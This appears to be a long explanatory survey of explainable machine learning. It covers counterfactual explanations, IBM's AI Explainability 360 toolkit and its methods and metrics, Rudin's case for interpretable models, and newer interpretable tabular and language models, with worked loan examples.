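### Changes that a person cannot make

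*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) notes that the original search by Wachter and colleagues has no rule against impossible advice. Its advice to the applicant could be to erase last year's late payments. The simplest fix is to forbid changes to certain features, such as age or past behaviour, or to allow changes in only one direction.

Barocas and colleagues show why it isn't enough to tell a rejected applicant which feature to change. The explanation is true of the model, but it assumes that everything else stays constant, while real actions often change several features at once. Suppose a lender's model uses income and time in the current job, and an applicant is told to earn $5,000 more. If they get the raise by changing employers, their time in the job drops to zero and the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a raise where they are, both features improve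 and a smaller raise might be enough.

Wachter and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They left out causal models on purpose, arguing that such models are hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals without them, for example to spot mistakes in their records. That argument works for checking data but is much weaker for advice about what to do next.

Later methods use real data to rule out unlikely changes. *FACE* (2019) looks for a path from the person to the desired outcome through regions with many real cases, because a change is more plausible if others have been in similar positions. IBM later added a nearest-neighbour method for contrastive explanations to its toolkit.

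*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) compared counterfactuals that stay close to real cases with ones that make the smallest change. The realistic ones required larger changes from the person but were more likely to hold under a different model with similar accuracy. The extra effort may be worthwhile for someone who needs a year to pay off a debt, because the lender could replace its model in the meantime.

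Researchers now expect a counterfactual to reverse the decision, change few features, stay close to the original case, be achievable and look like real data. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), only the first of these has clear guidelines for measurement. Whether a change is achievable depends on the person. One applicant could pay off a debt next week with help from family, while another would need years. Barocas and colleagues observe that a lender can account for this only by collecting more private information about the people it is trying to help.

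## AI Explainability 360 at its release in 2019

CEM, ProtoDash and ProfWeight began as separate research papers. On 8 August 2019, IBM Research released all three, along with five more of its own methods, in a Python toolkit called AI Explainability 360 (AIX360). In *Introducing AI Explainability 360*, IBM Fellow Aleksandra Mojsilovic cited an IBM survey in which 68% of business leaders expected customers to demand more explainability within three years. She told VentureBeat that organisations won't use AI unless they trust its decisions, and that the industry's progress on trustworthy AI had been "painfully slow". IBM also had a commercial interest, since the toolkit complemented Watson OpenScale, its platform for managing clients' AI systems.

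Mojsilovic aimed the release at data scientists, policymakers and the general public. Running the methods requires programming, so IBM added a web demonstration, a glossary and written guidance for people who can't program.

Some observers were sceptical. In TechTarget's *IBM interprets machine models with AI Explainability kit*, the analyst Ronald Schmelzer said the toolkit helped data scientists but did not solve the underlying problem of inexplicable algorithms. MacSurfer's *IBM offers explainable AI toolkit, but it's open to interpretation* pointed out that a company would first have to decide what kind of explanation it wanted to give, and why. IBM had published a decision tree of questions to help with that choice.

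### Choosing a method by answering questions

The user first chooses between a static explanation, which stays the same once given, and an interactive one, which the user can question further. The next choice is between explaining a dataset and explaining a model. For a model, the user then chooses between local and global explanations, and so on down to a method. These are all the endpoints in the tree that Arya and colleagues published:

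| Answers | Method in the first release |
|---|---|
| Interactive | None |
| Static, data, samples | ProtoDash |
| Static, data, features | DIP-VAE |
| Static, data, distributions | None |
| Static, model, local, post hoc, samples | ProtoDash |
| Static, model, local, post hoc, features | CEM or CEM-MAF |
| Static, model, local, self-explaining | TED |
| Static, model, global, directly interpretable | BRCG or GLRM |
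| Static, model, global, post hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight |
| Static, model, global, post hoc, visualisation | None |

A self-explaining model gives a reason with each decision, even if nobody can read its internal workings.

Arya and colleagues marked the three empty branches with question marks and invited other researchers to fill them. They knew of little work on interactive explanations or on explaining data through distributions. The third branch, visualisation, was empty even though partial dependence plots belong there and were already 18 years old. IBM had built the toolkit from its own recent research, so it left out some of the most familiar methods in the field.

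For a bank, the tree leads to ProtoDash for a loan officer, CEM for a refused applicant and ProfWeight for an executive who wants to understand the model as a whole. The last choice is doubtful, because ProfWeight's simple model doesn't learn from the network's predictions. Arya and colleagues also mention training BRCG, a method that learns short rules, on the original model's predictions. This would suit the executive better, because it would produce a true surrogate whose fidelity the bank could measure.

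The tree's questions are all about the kind of explanation a person wants. They don't cover the user's access to the model or how faithful the explanation is likely to be. A bank that bought its model from a supplier could follow the tree to CEM and only then discover that CEM needs the model's gradients.

### The eight original methods, plus LIME and SHAP

The second release, version 0.2.0, added LIME and several variants of SHAP (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020, *AI Explainability 360*). The table includes them.

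| Method | What it explains | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRCG | Its own decisions | Labelled data | A short set of yes/no rules |
| GLRM | Its own predictions | Labelled data | A weighted sum of rules |
| TED | Its own decisions | Data labelled with decisions and reasons | A decision and a reason |
| DIP-VAE | A set of images | The images, without labels | A few learned features |
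| ProtoDash | A dataset or one decision | The data, plus the model's classes if explaining a decision | Real cases with weights |
| CEM | One decision | White-box access | What must be present and what must be absent |
| CEM-MAF | One decision about an image | White-box access | The same, with absences given as concepts |
| ProfWeight | A neural network as a whole, in IBM's classification | White-box access and labelled data | A retrained simple model |
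| LIME | One decision | Black-box access | Weights from a local linear model |
| SHAP | One decision | Black-box access, though some variants read the model | A contribution for each feature |

Only four of the toolkit's original eight algorithms are post-hoc explainers, even counting ProfWeight. BRCG, GLRM and TED train new models, and DIP-VAE describes a dataset. Schmelzer's remark was therefore fair, although avoiding an unreadable model can be better than explaining it.

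### TED: learning the reasons along with the decisions

TED, short for Teaching Explanations for Decisions, trains a classifier much as a supervisor trains a new loan officer, by teaching both which applications to refuse and what reason to give. Training data normally contains features X and a decision Y for each case. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adds an explanation E written by an expert. The method joins each decision to its explanation to make a single class, YE, and trains any ordinary classifier to predict these combined classes. The software then splits the predicted class for a new case back into a decision and a reason.

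Suppose the lender's officers had attached one of three reasons to every past decision. They wrote "pays on time" for applicants without late payments, "debts are small" for those with late payments but low debt, and "struggling with existing debt" for those with both problems. Two decisions would become three classes:

- approve, pays on time
- approve, debts are small
- refuse, struggling with existing debt

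A classifier trained on these classes would refuse the applicant with all three features and give the third reason. The wording comes from the officers, so an applicant would probably understand it better than a list of SHAP values.

Few real datasets include reasons for their labels, so IBM made a synthetic one about employees who might leave a company. A script generated 10,000 employees with eight features, such as job, salary competitiveness and time in the current position. It then applied 25 rules, based on common situations such as going a long time without promotion, to label who was at risk of leaving. The number of the matching rule served as the explanation. Several rules can express the same idea, because "not being paid competitively" may mean something different in each department.

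This dataset is easier than a real one would be because the same rules produced both the labels and the reasons, so the correct reason can always be worked out from the features. Human experts disagree and sometimes leave out their real reasons. Each class also has less data, since 10,000 employees spread over 25 rules gives at most 400 examples per rule on average. Hind and colleagues report highly accurate explanations and no loss of accuracy in the decisions, but both of their tests, on tic-tac-toe moves and loan repayment, also used synthetic data.

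TED's explanations are designed to be plausible, but nothing in the method makes them faithful. If officers had written "short credit history" on every refusal where it applied, TED would learn to repeat it. Its explanations count as accurate when they match what the expert would have written, so they could be perfectly accurate and still give a false reason, since credit history never changes the lender's decisions.

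One advantage of TED is that it can only output reasons from a fixed list, however the classifier works internally. An auditor can therefore read every possible reason, including any like "lives in the wrong postcode", before the system makes any decisions.

### DIP-VAE: finding features in images

Unlike a loan table, an image has no named features, only pixels. DIP-VAE, the Disentangled Inferred Prior Variational Autoencoder, is designed to find a few features that summarise a collection of images. Like the autoencoder in CEM, it learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. It also adds a penalty when those numbers vary together across the dataset, which is meant to make each number control a different property, such as size or colour.

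To find out what a number means, someone has to change it, rebuild the image and look at the result. Arya and colleagues say only that the features may have a meaning people can recognise. Removing correlations doesn't guarantee such a meaning and can hide a real distinction. If every applicant with late payments also had high debt, and vice versa, a single number could represent both, even though they are separate problems.

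DIP-VAE doesn't explain any decision by itself, but other explainers can use the features it learns. CEM-MAF's explanation of the skin lesion used features of this kind.

### Software classes and a typical call

In the code, IBM grouped the explainers by the stage of the work at which a data scientist would use them. Each group has a base class, which is a template that new methods extend:

| Base class | Purpose | Methods in the first release |
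|---|---|---|
| DIExplainer | Explaining data | ProtoDash, DIP-VAE |
| DISExplainer | Training a model that needs no separate explainer | BRCG, GLRM, TED |
| LocalWBExplainer | One decision, white-box | CEM, CEM-MAF |
| LocalBBExplainer | One decision, black-box | None |
| GlobalWBExplainer | A whole model, white-box | ProfWeight |
| GlobalBBExplainer | A whole model, black-box | None |

Both black-box classes were empty at launch. A lender that could only query its supplier's model could use ProtoDash or train BRCG on the model's predictions. LIME and SHAP were later added to the local black-box class, according to *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021).

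IBM modelled the interface on scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. To use BRCG, a programmer creates the explainer, calls `fit` on the training data and calls `explain` to print the rules. ProtoDash has no `fit` step and never receives the model. Its `explain` function takes the case, a set of past cases and the number of prototypes wanted. CEM takes the trained model first and then one case. With the settings from IBM's credit tutorial, the call looks like this:

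```
explainer = CEMExplainer(network)
explainer.explain_instance(applicant, "PN", None, 0.2, 9, 1000,
                           10.0, 0.1, 100, 0.01, 1.0, 0.5)
```

"PN" requests a pertinent negative, and None means that there is no autoencoder to keep the result realistic. The margin κ is 0.2, the starting value of c is 10 and β is 0.1. The 100 is γ, which has no effect without an autoencoder. With the common interface, programmers don't have to learn eight separate packages, but they still have to understand each method well enough to set its parameters.

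CEM and CEM-MAF came with ready-made support only for models built in Keras, one of several neural network frameworks. The project's repository page, IBM's *AI Explainability 360* (2019), strongly recommended installing the toolkit in its own Python environment because it needed specific versions of many packages that could conflict with others.

### The credit demonstration

IBM showed how the methods fit together in a web demonstration and a longer programming tutorial. Both follow a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer, and use 10,459 real home equity credit applications released by FICO. Each application has 23 features and a record of whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

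The data scientist wants to check the whole model before the bank uses it. In the AI Explainability 360 tutorial, BRCG learns two rules. One predicts trouble for anyone with a risk estimate of 75 or less (higher is better) and at most 17 satisfactory accounts. The other predicts trouble for anyone with a risk estimate of 72 or less and more than 17 such accounts. These rules are right on 69.7% of new cases. A GLRM model with 36 terms is right on 72.6%, and the data scientist can inspect it as 14 graphs, one for each feature it uses.

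The officer and the customer, however, receive explanations of a different model, a small neural network that is right 72.2% of the time. The data scientist has therefore checked models that don't make the decisions. This is reasonable in a tutorial meant to demonstrate different methods, but a bank that copied it would approve one model and deploy another. The bank would also have little reason to use the network, since the readable GLRM model is slightly more accurate.

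The web demonstration's example for the officer is an applicant named Robert. ProtoDash finds three similar past customers, James, Danielle and Franklin, who all defaulted. The officer notices that all four had a credit inquiry less than a month ago and decides to refuse Robert for now. This is a weak basis for a refusal, because ProtoDash finds similar people but doesn't identify what causes defaults. Franklin's record also lists no inquiries in the previous six months, which contradicts the recent inquiry the officer relies on. The demonstration was meant to teach good practice, but it shows how easily a person can read a reason into a list of similar cases.

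The tutorial's customer is the applicant from the earlier ProtoDash example, whom the network rated a bad risk. CEM finds a pertinent negative with three changes:

| | Applicant | Version the network accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 65 | 80.8 |
| Average months on file | 52 | 65.6 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 21.4 |

All three changes normally go with lower risk, but they make poor advice. Nobody can have 21.4 accounts, and opening several new ones would presumably lower the average months on file. The risk estimate is a combined score that the applicant can't change directly. This applicant's balances on credit cards and similar debt stand at 57% of the limit, but CEM can't suggest the seemingly obvious step of paying them down, because its pertinent negatives only add features or increase their values.

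Under the data scientist's BRCG rules, this customer would also get different advice, because raising the risk estimate to 76 would be enough on its own. Each answer is correct for its own model, but the customer needs the one for the model the bank uses.

The tutorial also uses CEM to explain an approval. The pertinent positive keeps the applicant's risk estimate of 74, their 61 satisfactory accounts and their perfect payment record, and reduces nearly everything else to zero, including the total number of accounts. The network still approves this case, even though no applicant could have 61 satisfactory accounts and zero accounts in total. An autoencoder might have ruled this out, but the tutorial doesn't use one.

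CEM's original output is just the altered case, so the toolkit adds an importance score for each feature. For a pertinent negative x′ it is

θ_j = 1 − exp(−|x_j − x′_j| / σ_j)

where σ_j is the feature's standard deviation. A feature that doesn't change scores 0, and one that changes by one standard deviation scores about 0.63. Unlike the similar-looking score for ProtoDash, this one does depend on the model, because the model determines which changes are necessary.

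### The faithfulness and monotonicity metrics

The toolkit includes two ways to score a feature attribution automatically. Arya and colleagues call them proxies and regard human evaluation as the gold standard. People can't judge faithfulness by inspection, so an automatic test would be useful if it works.

The faithfulness metric replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value, records the model's probability for the original class, and restores the feature before moving on to the next. The score is

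φ = −ρ(θ, p)

Here θ is the list of attributions, p is the list of recorded probabilities and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The minus sign makes higher scores better, because removing an important feature should lower the probability.

For the refused applicant, take the risk score as the probability of refusal, and use the SHAP values measured against an applicant with none of the three features:

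| Feature removed | Attribution | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| High debt | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Short history | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The correlation is −0.99, so the faithfulness score is 0.99, almost perfect.

Each feature must be restored before the next is removed. AIX360's *Metrics* documentation page describes the features as removed "incrementally", which a reader could take to mean that they stay removed. If they did, the risks would be 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the same attributions would score −0.91.

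The monotonicity metric starts from the baseline and adds the features back, from least to most important. The explanation passes if the probability rises at each step. Adding short history, then high debt, then late payments raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.85, so the SHAP values pass this test too.

The applicant's features would pass the monotonicity test in any order, because every feature in the loan model raises the risk, whichever others are present. Even adding them in the reverse of the correct order gives rising risks of 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.85. The test can detect an explanation that lists a feature as raising the risk when it lowers it, but here it can't distinguish the best ranking from the worst.

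The faithfulness score is more informative, but it can reward the wrong attributions:

| Attributions for late payments, high debt and short history | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| SHAP: 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.99 |
| SHAP with the first two swapped: 0.30, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.90 |
| LIME: 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.999 |
| Effect of removing each feature alone: 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 | 1.00 |

The attributions that count the interaction between late payments and debt twice get the perfect score, because the metric measures exactly the effect of removing each feature alone. A correlation also ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by 100 would not change the score.

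Redundant features cause a more serious failure. Suppose a different lender adds 0.50 to the risk if an applicant has late payments, high debt or both, and adds 0.05 for a short history. For an applicant with all three, the Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. Removing either late payments or high debt alone changes nothing, because the other still adds the 0.50. Removing short history lowers the risk by 0.05. The Shapley values therefore get a faithfulness score of −1, the worst possible. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had designed their 2010 method to avoid this flaw.

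Neither metric can detect a misleading baseline. The refused applicant's debt gets a SHAP value of zero because the baseline also has high debt, yet the applicant's SHAP values get a perfect faithfulness score of 1 if the metric uses the same baseline.

IBM's example notebook for AIX360 applied both metrics to LIME's explanations of a model that identifies iris flowers from four measurements. On the test flowers, 83% of the explanations were monotonic and the average faithfulness was 0.47, which the notebook describes as "fairly good". However, the standard deviation was 0.63. Scores that average 0.47 and never exceed 1 can't vary that much unless some are negative, so for some flowers, the measurements LIME ranked higher tended to matter less in this test. Part of the problem may lie with the test rather than LIME, because the baseline was zero for every measurement and no flower has petals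 of zero length.

A comparison with random attributions would have made the 83% easier to interpret. Quantus' *User guidelines*, written for a later library of evaluation methods, recommend this kind of control. They also warn that most metrics of this type don't account for nonlinear interactions between features, and that no single metric is enough. IBM's test is still used, and Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists it as "Monotonicity-Arya".

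### Rival toolkits

Several other free toolkits existed by 2019. Arya and colleagues compared AI Explainability 360 with eight of them, including Alibi from the company Seldon, Microsoft's InterpretML and the academic project DALEX. IBM made the comparison itself and chose the categories.

| | AIX360 | Alibi | InterpretML | DALEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains data | Yes | No | No | No |
| Directly interpretable models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
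| Local post-hoc | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global post-hoc | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explanations in the user's own terms | Yes | No | No | No |
| Metrics | Yes | No | No | No |

AIX360 is the only toolkit in the comparison table with a "yes" in every row, but a single method is enough for a "yes". For example, its "yes" for global post-hoc explanation is based only on ProfWeight. The row for explanations in the user's own terms describes what TED, another AIX360 method, does, so other toolkits were unlikely to qualify.

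Alibi's single "yes" covers several local methods, including counterfactuals and IBM's own CEM. DALEX already had LIME and SHAP, which AIX360 lacked at launch. It could also plot a model's behaviour against its inputs, one of the branches IBM had left empty. DALEX was probably more useful than AIX360 in August 2019 for a data scientist who wanted the standard explanations of an existing model.

Assigning the categories also involved judgment. In slides from November 2019, Arya and colleagues ticked two categories for Alibi and one for DALEX, while in their paper they ticked one for Alibi and two for DALEX. The 2020 version of the paper expanded the comparison to 13 rival toolkits. AIX360 was still the only toolkit with all six categories, and modelStudio, an interactive tool related to DALEX, came closest with four.

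IBM could more credibly claim that its teaching material set the toolkit apart. The first release included five tutorials, on credit, healthcare costs, skin images, health surveys and employee retention, and 13 programming notebooks in all. It also had a web demonstration for people who don't program, which Arya and colleagues believed no other toolkit had.

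## The case for models that need no explainer, 2019 to 2026

IBM's toolkit offers both readable models and post-hoc explainers. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks only readable models belong in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in a journal in 2019), she urges courts, hospitals and lenders to stop attaching explanations to models that nobody can read.

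### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin's central claim is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model on every input, nobody would need the original. For example, the rule "refuse anyone with both late payments and high debt" matches the loan model on all eight decisions, so a lender that needed only the decisions could replace the model with the rule.

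An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin argues that users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. An explanation can also match the model's predictions for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret risk score used in US bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. She prefers to call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

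The claim is too strong for some local explanations. "With lower debt, you would have received the loan" is exactly true of the loan model but describes only a small part of it. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is instead that the smallest change may differ from person to person and that relevant facts may lie outside the database.

### Is a readable model less accurate?

Rudin argues that a model need not be complex to be accurate. She says complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones on well-prepared, structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by using the results to find and correct errors in the data.

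Her best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and a model with three rules. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar error rates. Clerks are also less likely to make a mistake when entering data for the shorter model. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

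Rudin's theory is that a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists. Rudin also concedes that the search can be computationally hard and take a lot of expert time.

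She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable alternative is. This rule seems hard to argue against, because without that figure a buyer can't tell how much accuracy the extra complexity adds.

### What defenders of explainers can reply

Many organisations already have a system they don't want to replace. Arya and colleagues describe a bank that wants to keep as much as possible of its loan process, which combines data-driven models with business rules. Banque de France's *tech sprint summary report* (2024) describes avoiding black boxes as often ideal "but unreachable in practice".

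Outsiders have even less choice. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) notes that Equifax and Wells Fargo both keep their credit models proprietary. Rudin answers that secrecy protects profits, and that COMPAS would apparently be readable if its owner published it. That is a good argument for changing the rules, but for now an auditor can only query a secret model.

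Images and text are difficult for Rudin's position because a pixel or a word means little by itself. Her example of a readable image model is a network that compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. The comparisons determine the answer, but the similarities still come from a neural network computation that nobody can read.

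Defenders can also say that an approximation is useful if its error is known. Anyone who can query the target model can check whether a surrogate gives the same answer for a particular applicant, and so can find the 10% of cases it gets wrong. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons, as the single split on late payments showed.

An imperfect explanation may be enough to find a model's faults. Rudin mentions a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, and says that even an "explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

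### BRCG: a short rule found by column generation

BRCG, short for Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation, learns a rule such as "refuse if (A and B) or (C and D)". Each bracket is a clause, and a case needs to satisfy only one. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, choose the clauses that minimise

missed refusals + wrongly caught approvals

subject to a limit on complexity. Each clause costs one unit plus one for each condition in it, so "late payments and high debt" costs three. An approved case that satisfies two clauses counts as two errors, since both clauses would have to go.

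With 30 yes/no features, a clause can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, which gives about 206 trillion possible clauses. Column generation avoids listing them all:

1. Start with a few clauses and find the best combination, allowing fractions of a clause.
2. Search for a missing clause that would improve this solution, and add it.
3. Repeat until the search finds no such clause or runs out of time.
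4. Choose the final rule from the collected clauses, this time without fractions.

The second step scores a missing clause by

a − Σ μ_i + λ(1 + m)

Here, a is the number of approved cases the clause would wrongly catch, m is the number of conditions in the clause, and the sum runs over the refused cases it would correctly catch. The current solution gives μ_i, the value of catching refused case i, and λ, the penalty for each unit of complexity. A negative score means that adding the clause could help.

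Suppose BRCG starts on the eight loan applicants with only "late payments" and "high debt" as clauses and a complexity limit of three. Each clause catches both refusals but also two approvals, so it makes as many errors as approving everyone. Each μ is then 1 and λ is 0. The clause "late payments and high debt" would catch both refusals and no approvals, for a score of −2. BRCG adds it, the errors fall to zero, and the search ends.

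Dash and colleagues varied the complexity limit on 15 datasets and compared BRCG with three other rule learners. BRCG had the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven datasets, while no rival led on more than two. They also compared its accuracy with that of a random forest, which combines 100 decision trees and is hard to read. The forest was more accurate on ten of the 15 datasets, but never by more than 3.6 percentage points. Some examples:

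| Data | BRCG accuracy | Random forest accuracy | BRCG complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 74.1% | 76.1% | 4.5 |
| Heart disease | 78.9% | 82.5% | 11.3 |
| Census incomes | 83.5% | 84.7% | 88.0 |
| Telescope signals | 85.3% | 86.6% | 93.0 |

The last two rules performed almost as well as the forest, but few people could keep a rule with a complexity of 90 in their heads. "Directly interpretable" describes a model's form and doesn't guarantee that the model is short.

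The original method uses a commercial solver that many users can't afford, so IBM's toolkit has a "light" version with a quicker, approximate search. In tests by Arya and colleagues, the light version's trade-offs were worse than the original's but better than those of the earlier rule learners.

### GLRM: adding up weighted rules

A BRCG rule gives a yes or no. GLRM, short for Generalized Linear Rule Models, gives a number. Wei, Dash and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Linear Rule Models*, compute

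η = β_0 + Σ_k β_k A_k

where A_k is 1 if the case satisfies rule k and 0 if it doesn't, and β_k is the rule's weight. To predict a probability, the model passes η through the same fixed curve as logistic regression. The loan formula already has this form, with "late payments and high debt" as a rule worth 0.40.

GLRM also uses column generation, but looks for rules that match the current model's errors. Suppose it starts with single-feature rules for the loan scores. The best fit is the earlier linear surrogate, which underestimates the risk by 0.10 for the two applicants who have both late payments and high debt. A rule that combines the two features would correct this, so GLRM adds it if the complexity penalty is small enough. It then refits all the weights, and a final fit without the penalty recovers the loan formula exactly.

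On the FICO credit data, Wei and colleagues found that GLRM's probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.178, against 0.180 for boosted trees, a strong but less readable method. But the GLRM model had a weighted rule count of about 52, and on another dataset the count passed 1,300. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that even tens of rules can take real effort to interpret, and they added graphs of the single-feature rules to help.

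### Turning either method into an explainer

Both methods learn from a table of cases with an answer for each. If the answers are real outcomes, such as who repaid, the result is a new model that could make the decisions itself. If they are another model's outputs, the same algorithm produces a surrogate for that model.

For the loan model, BRCG would learn the refusal rule from the decisions, while GLRM could learn the full formula from the scores, including the interaction that the linear surrogate missed. Real target models are rarely this simple, so the lender should check the surrogate's fidelity and test it against real outcomes. If the surrogate predicts repayment as well as the original, Rudin would advise using it for the decisions.

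### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO held a competition on the home equity data that IBM's credit tutorial also uses. IBM's researchers used BRCG to enter a model with two rules, which Hind and colleagues later wrote out. It predicts that an applicant will repay satisfactorily if either row applies:

| Satisfactory accounts | Risk estimate | Balances on credit cards and similar debt |
|---|---|---|
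| 23 or more | At least 70 | At most 63% of the limit |
| 22 or fewer | At least 76 | At most 78% of the limit |

The two rules were right 72% of the time, and the best model of any kind reached about 74%. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right 52.2% of the time, based on the class shares in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021). The rules achieve most of the best model's improvement over that baseline, but they make about 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the best model does.

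IBM won first place. Arya and colleagues describe the scoring, drawing on a presentation by FICO. Data scientists who knew the field saw each entry's local and global explanations, but not its predictions, and had to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. FICO did not disclose the scores.

This test suits a two-rule model because anyone who applies the rules correctly will always get the model's answer. The win is good evidence that experts can use short rules quickly and accurately. It doesn't show that applicants would understand the rules or that loan officers would make better decisions. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) also objects that the prediction task didn't require good explanations, since an unreadable algorithm could solve it by predicting accurately.

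The risk estimate, an input to both winning rules, is not very readable either. It is itself a combined score, and *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) removed it from the same data because it made explanations more opaque.

Under the rules, an applicant with a risk estimate of 80, balances at 70% of the limit and 22 satisfactory accounts passes but, oddly, would fail with a 23rd satisfactory account. A bank would probably want to fix this, and it can find the problem just by reading the table.

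Rudin's team at Duke also entered a readable model and won a separate prize. Rudin says FICO had told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* describes one team as breaking the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. In its announcement of the winners, FICO said only that the models had to be accurate and explainable. Rudin concluded that readable models performed as well as black boxes on this data.

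### The accuracy gap in 2026

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares readable models on 216 real datasets. The usual leaders at predicting a number were the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a learned curve for each feature, and a method that searches for a short formula. No method led consistently at predicting a class, as in lending. Methods that aimed for very compact models also took much longer to train. The study compares readable models only with each other, so it can't show how they compare with the best black boxes, but it cites earlier work by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

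Black-box models have improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are trained on many tables in advance, then use a new table's labelled rows to make predictions without further training. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that one of them, TabPFN-2.5, substantially outperformed tuned tree-based models on a benchmark. A readable model that only matches boosted trees may therefore perform worse than the best available model.

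Researchers have responded by making the last step of a foundation model readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model performed on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Unlike a ProtoDash prototype, a case with a large weight influenced the prediction.

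*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, which fits a local linear model for each case, as LIME does, but uses that model to make the prediction. TICL³ first fits one weighted sum to a foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find similar past cases and fits a correction to the errors on those cases. The combined weights give the class scores, so each feature's contribution is exact. Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, in 266.

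So the loss in accuracy can be small, but these models are much harder to read than two rules. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how the features affected the choice of similar cases or the fitted weights. The weights can also differ from one applicant to the next, so a regulator has no single rule to review.

### Language models built to be readable

For text, the most ambitious attempt so far is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, added a concept module just before the layer that chooses the output words. A word's score is an exact sum of contributions, including those from named concepts. Developers can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output without retraining the model.

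This required labels, so the team built a system that reduced hundreds of millions of tags to more than 33,000 concepts. They used those concepts to label over a trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. They then trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by 150 billion more with extra code and mathematics.

Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked words, which also helps with the baseline problem in LIME and SHAP. Because masks appear throughout its training, an explainer can remove a word by masking it and still give the model the kind of input it was trained on.

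The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the performance penalty for adding concepts stayed roughly fixed as computing power grew a thousandfold, and the team's measures of interpretability improved. This is strong evidence against the idea that the penalty must grow with scale, though eight billion parameters is small for a language model and the team chose its own measures of interpretability.

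A model restricted to predefined concepts may also lose information it needs for its task, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). Steerling-8B can use information that has no concept label, which protects its performance but leaves part of the output unexplained. The sum shows how much each concept contributed to a word, but an ordinary transformer network determines which concepts are active. A user would still need an explainer to find out why the network activated "debt" in a particular sentence.

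## Tests of whether explanations are faithful, 2018 to 2026

Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that nobody knows the model's true reasons in most of the settings where people use explainers, so researchers usually can't check an explanation against them. Instead, researchers test explainers on models simple enough to read, delete features and watch the output, or scramble the model to see whether the explanation changes.

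### Models with known reasons

When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on small models, they checked only whether it found the right features. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, also checked the numerical values in the explanations. They trained a linear regression to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features and explained 100 of its predictions with seven methods. They argued that a good explainer should recover a linear model exactly, since the explanation is also linear.

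Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, returned the model's weights. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and two simpler methods returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If each year of schooling adds 0.5 years to predicted life expectancy and a country averages 10 years of schooling, the first two methods would report 0.5 and the others would report 5.

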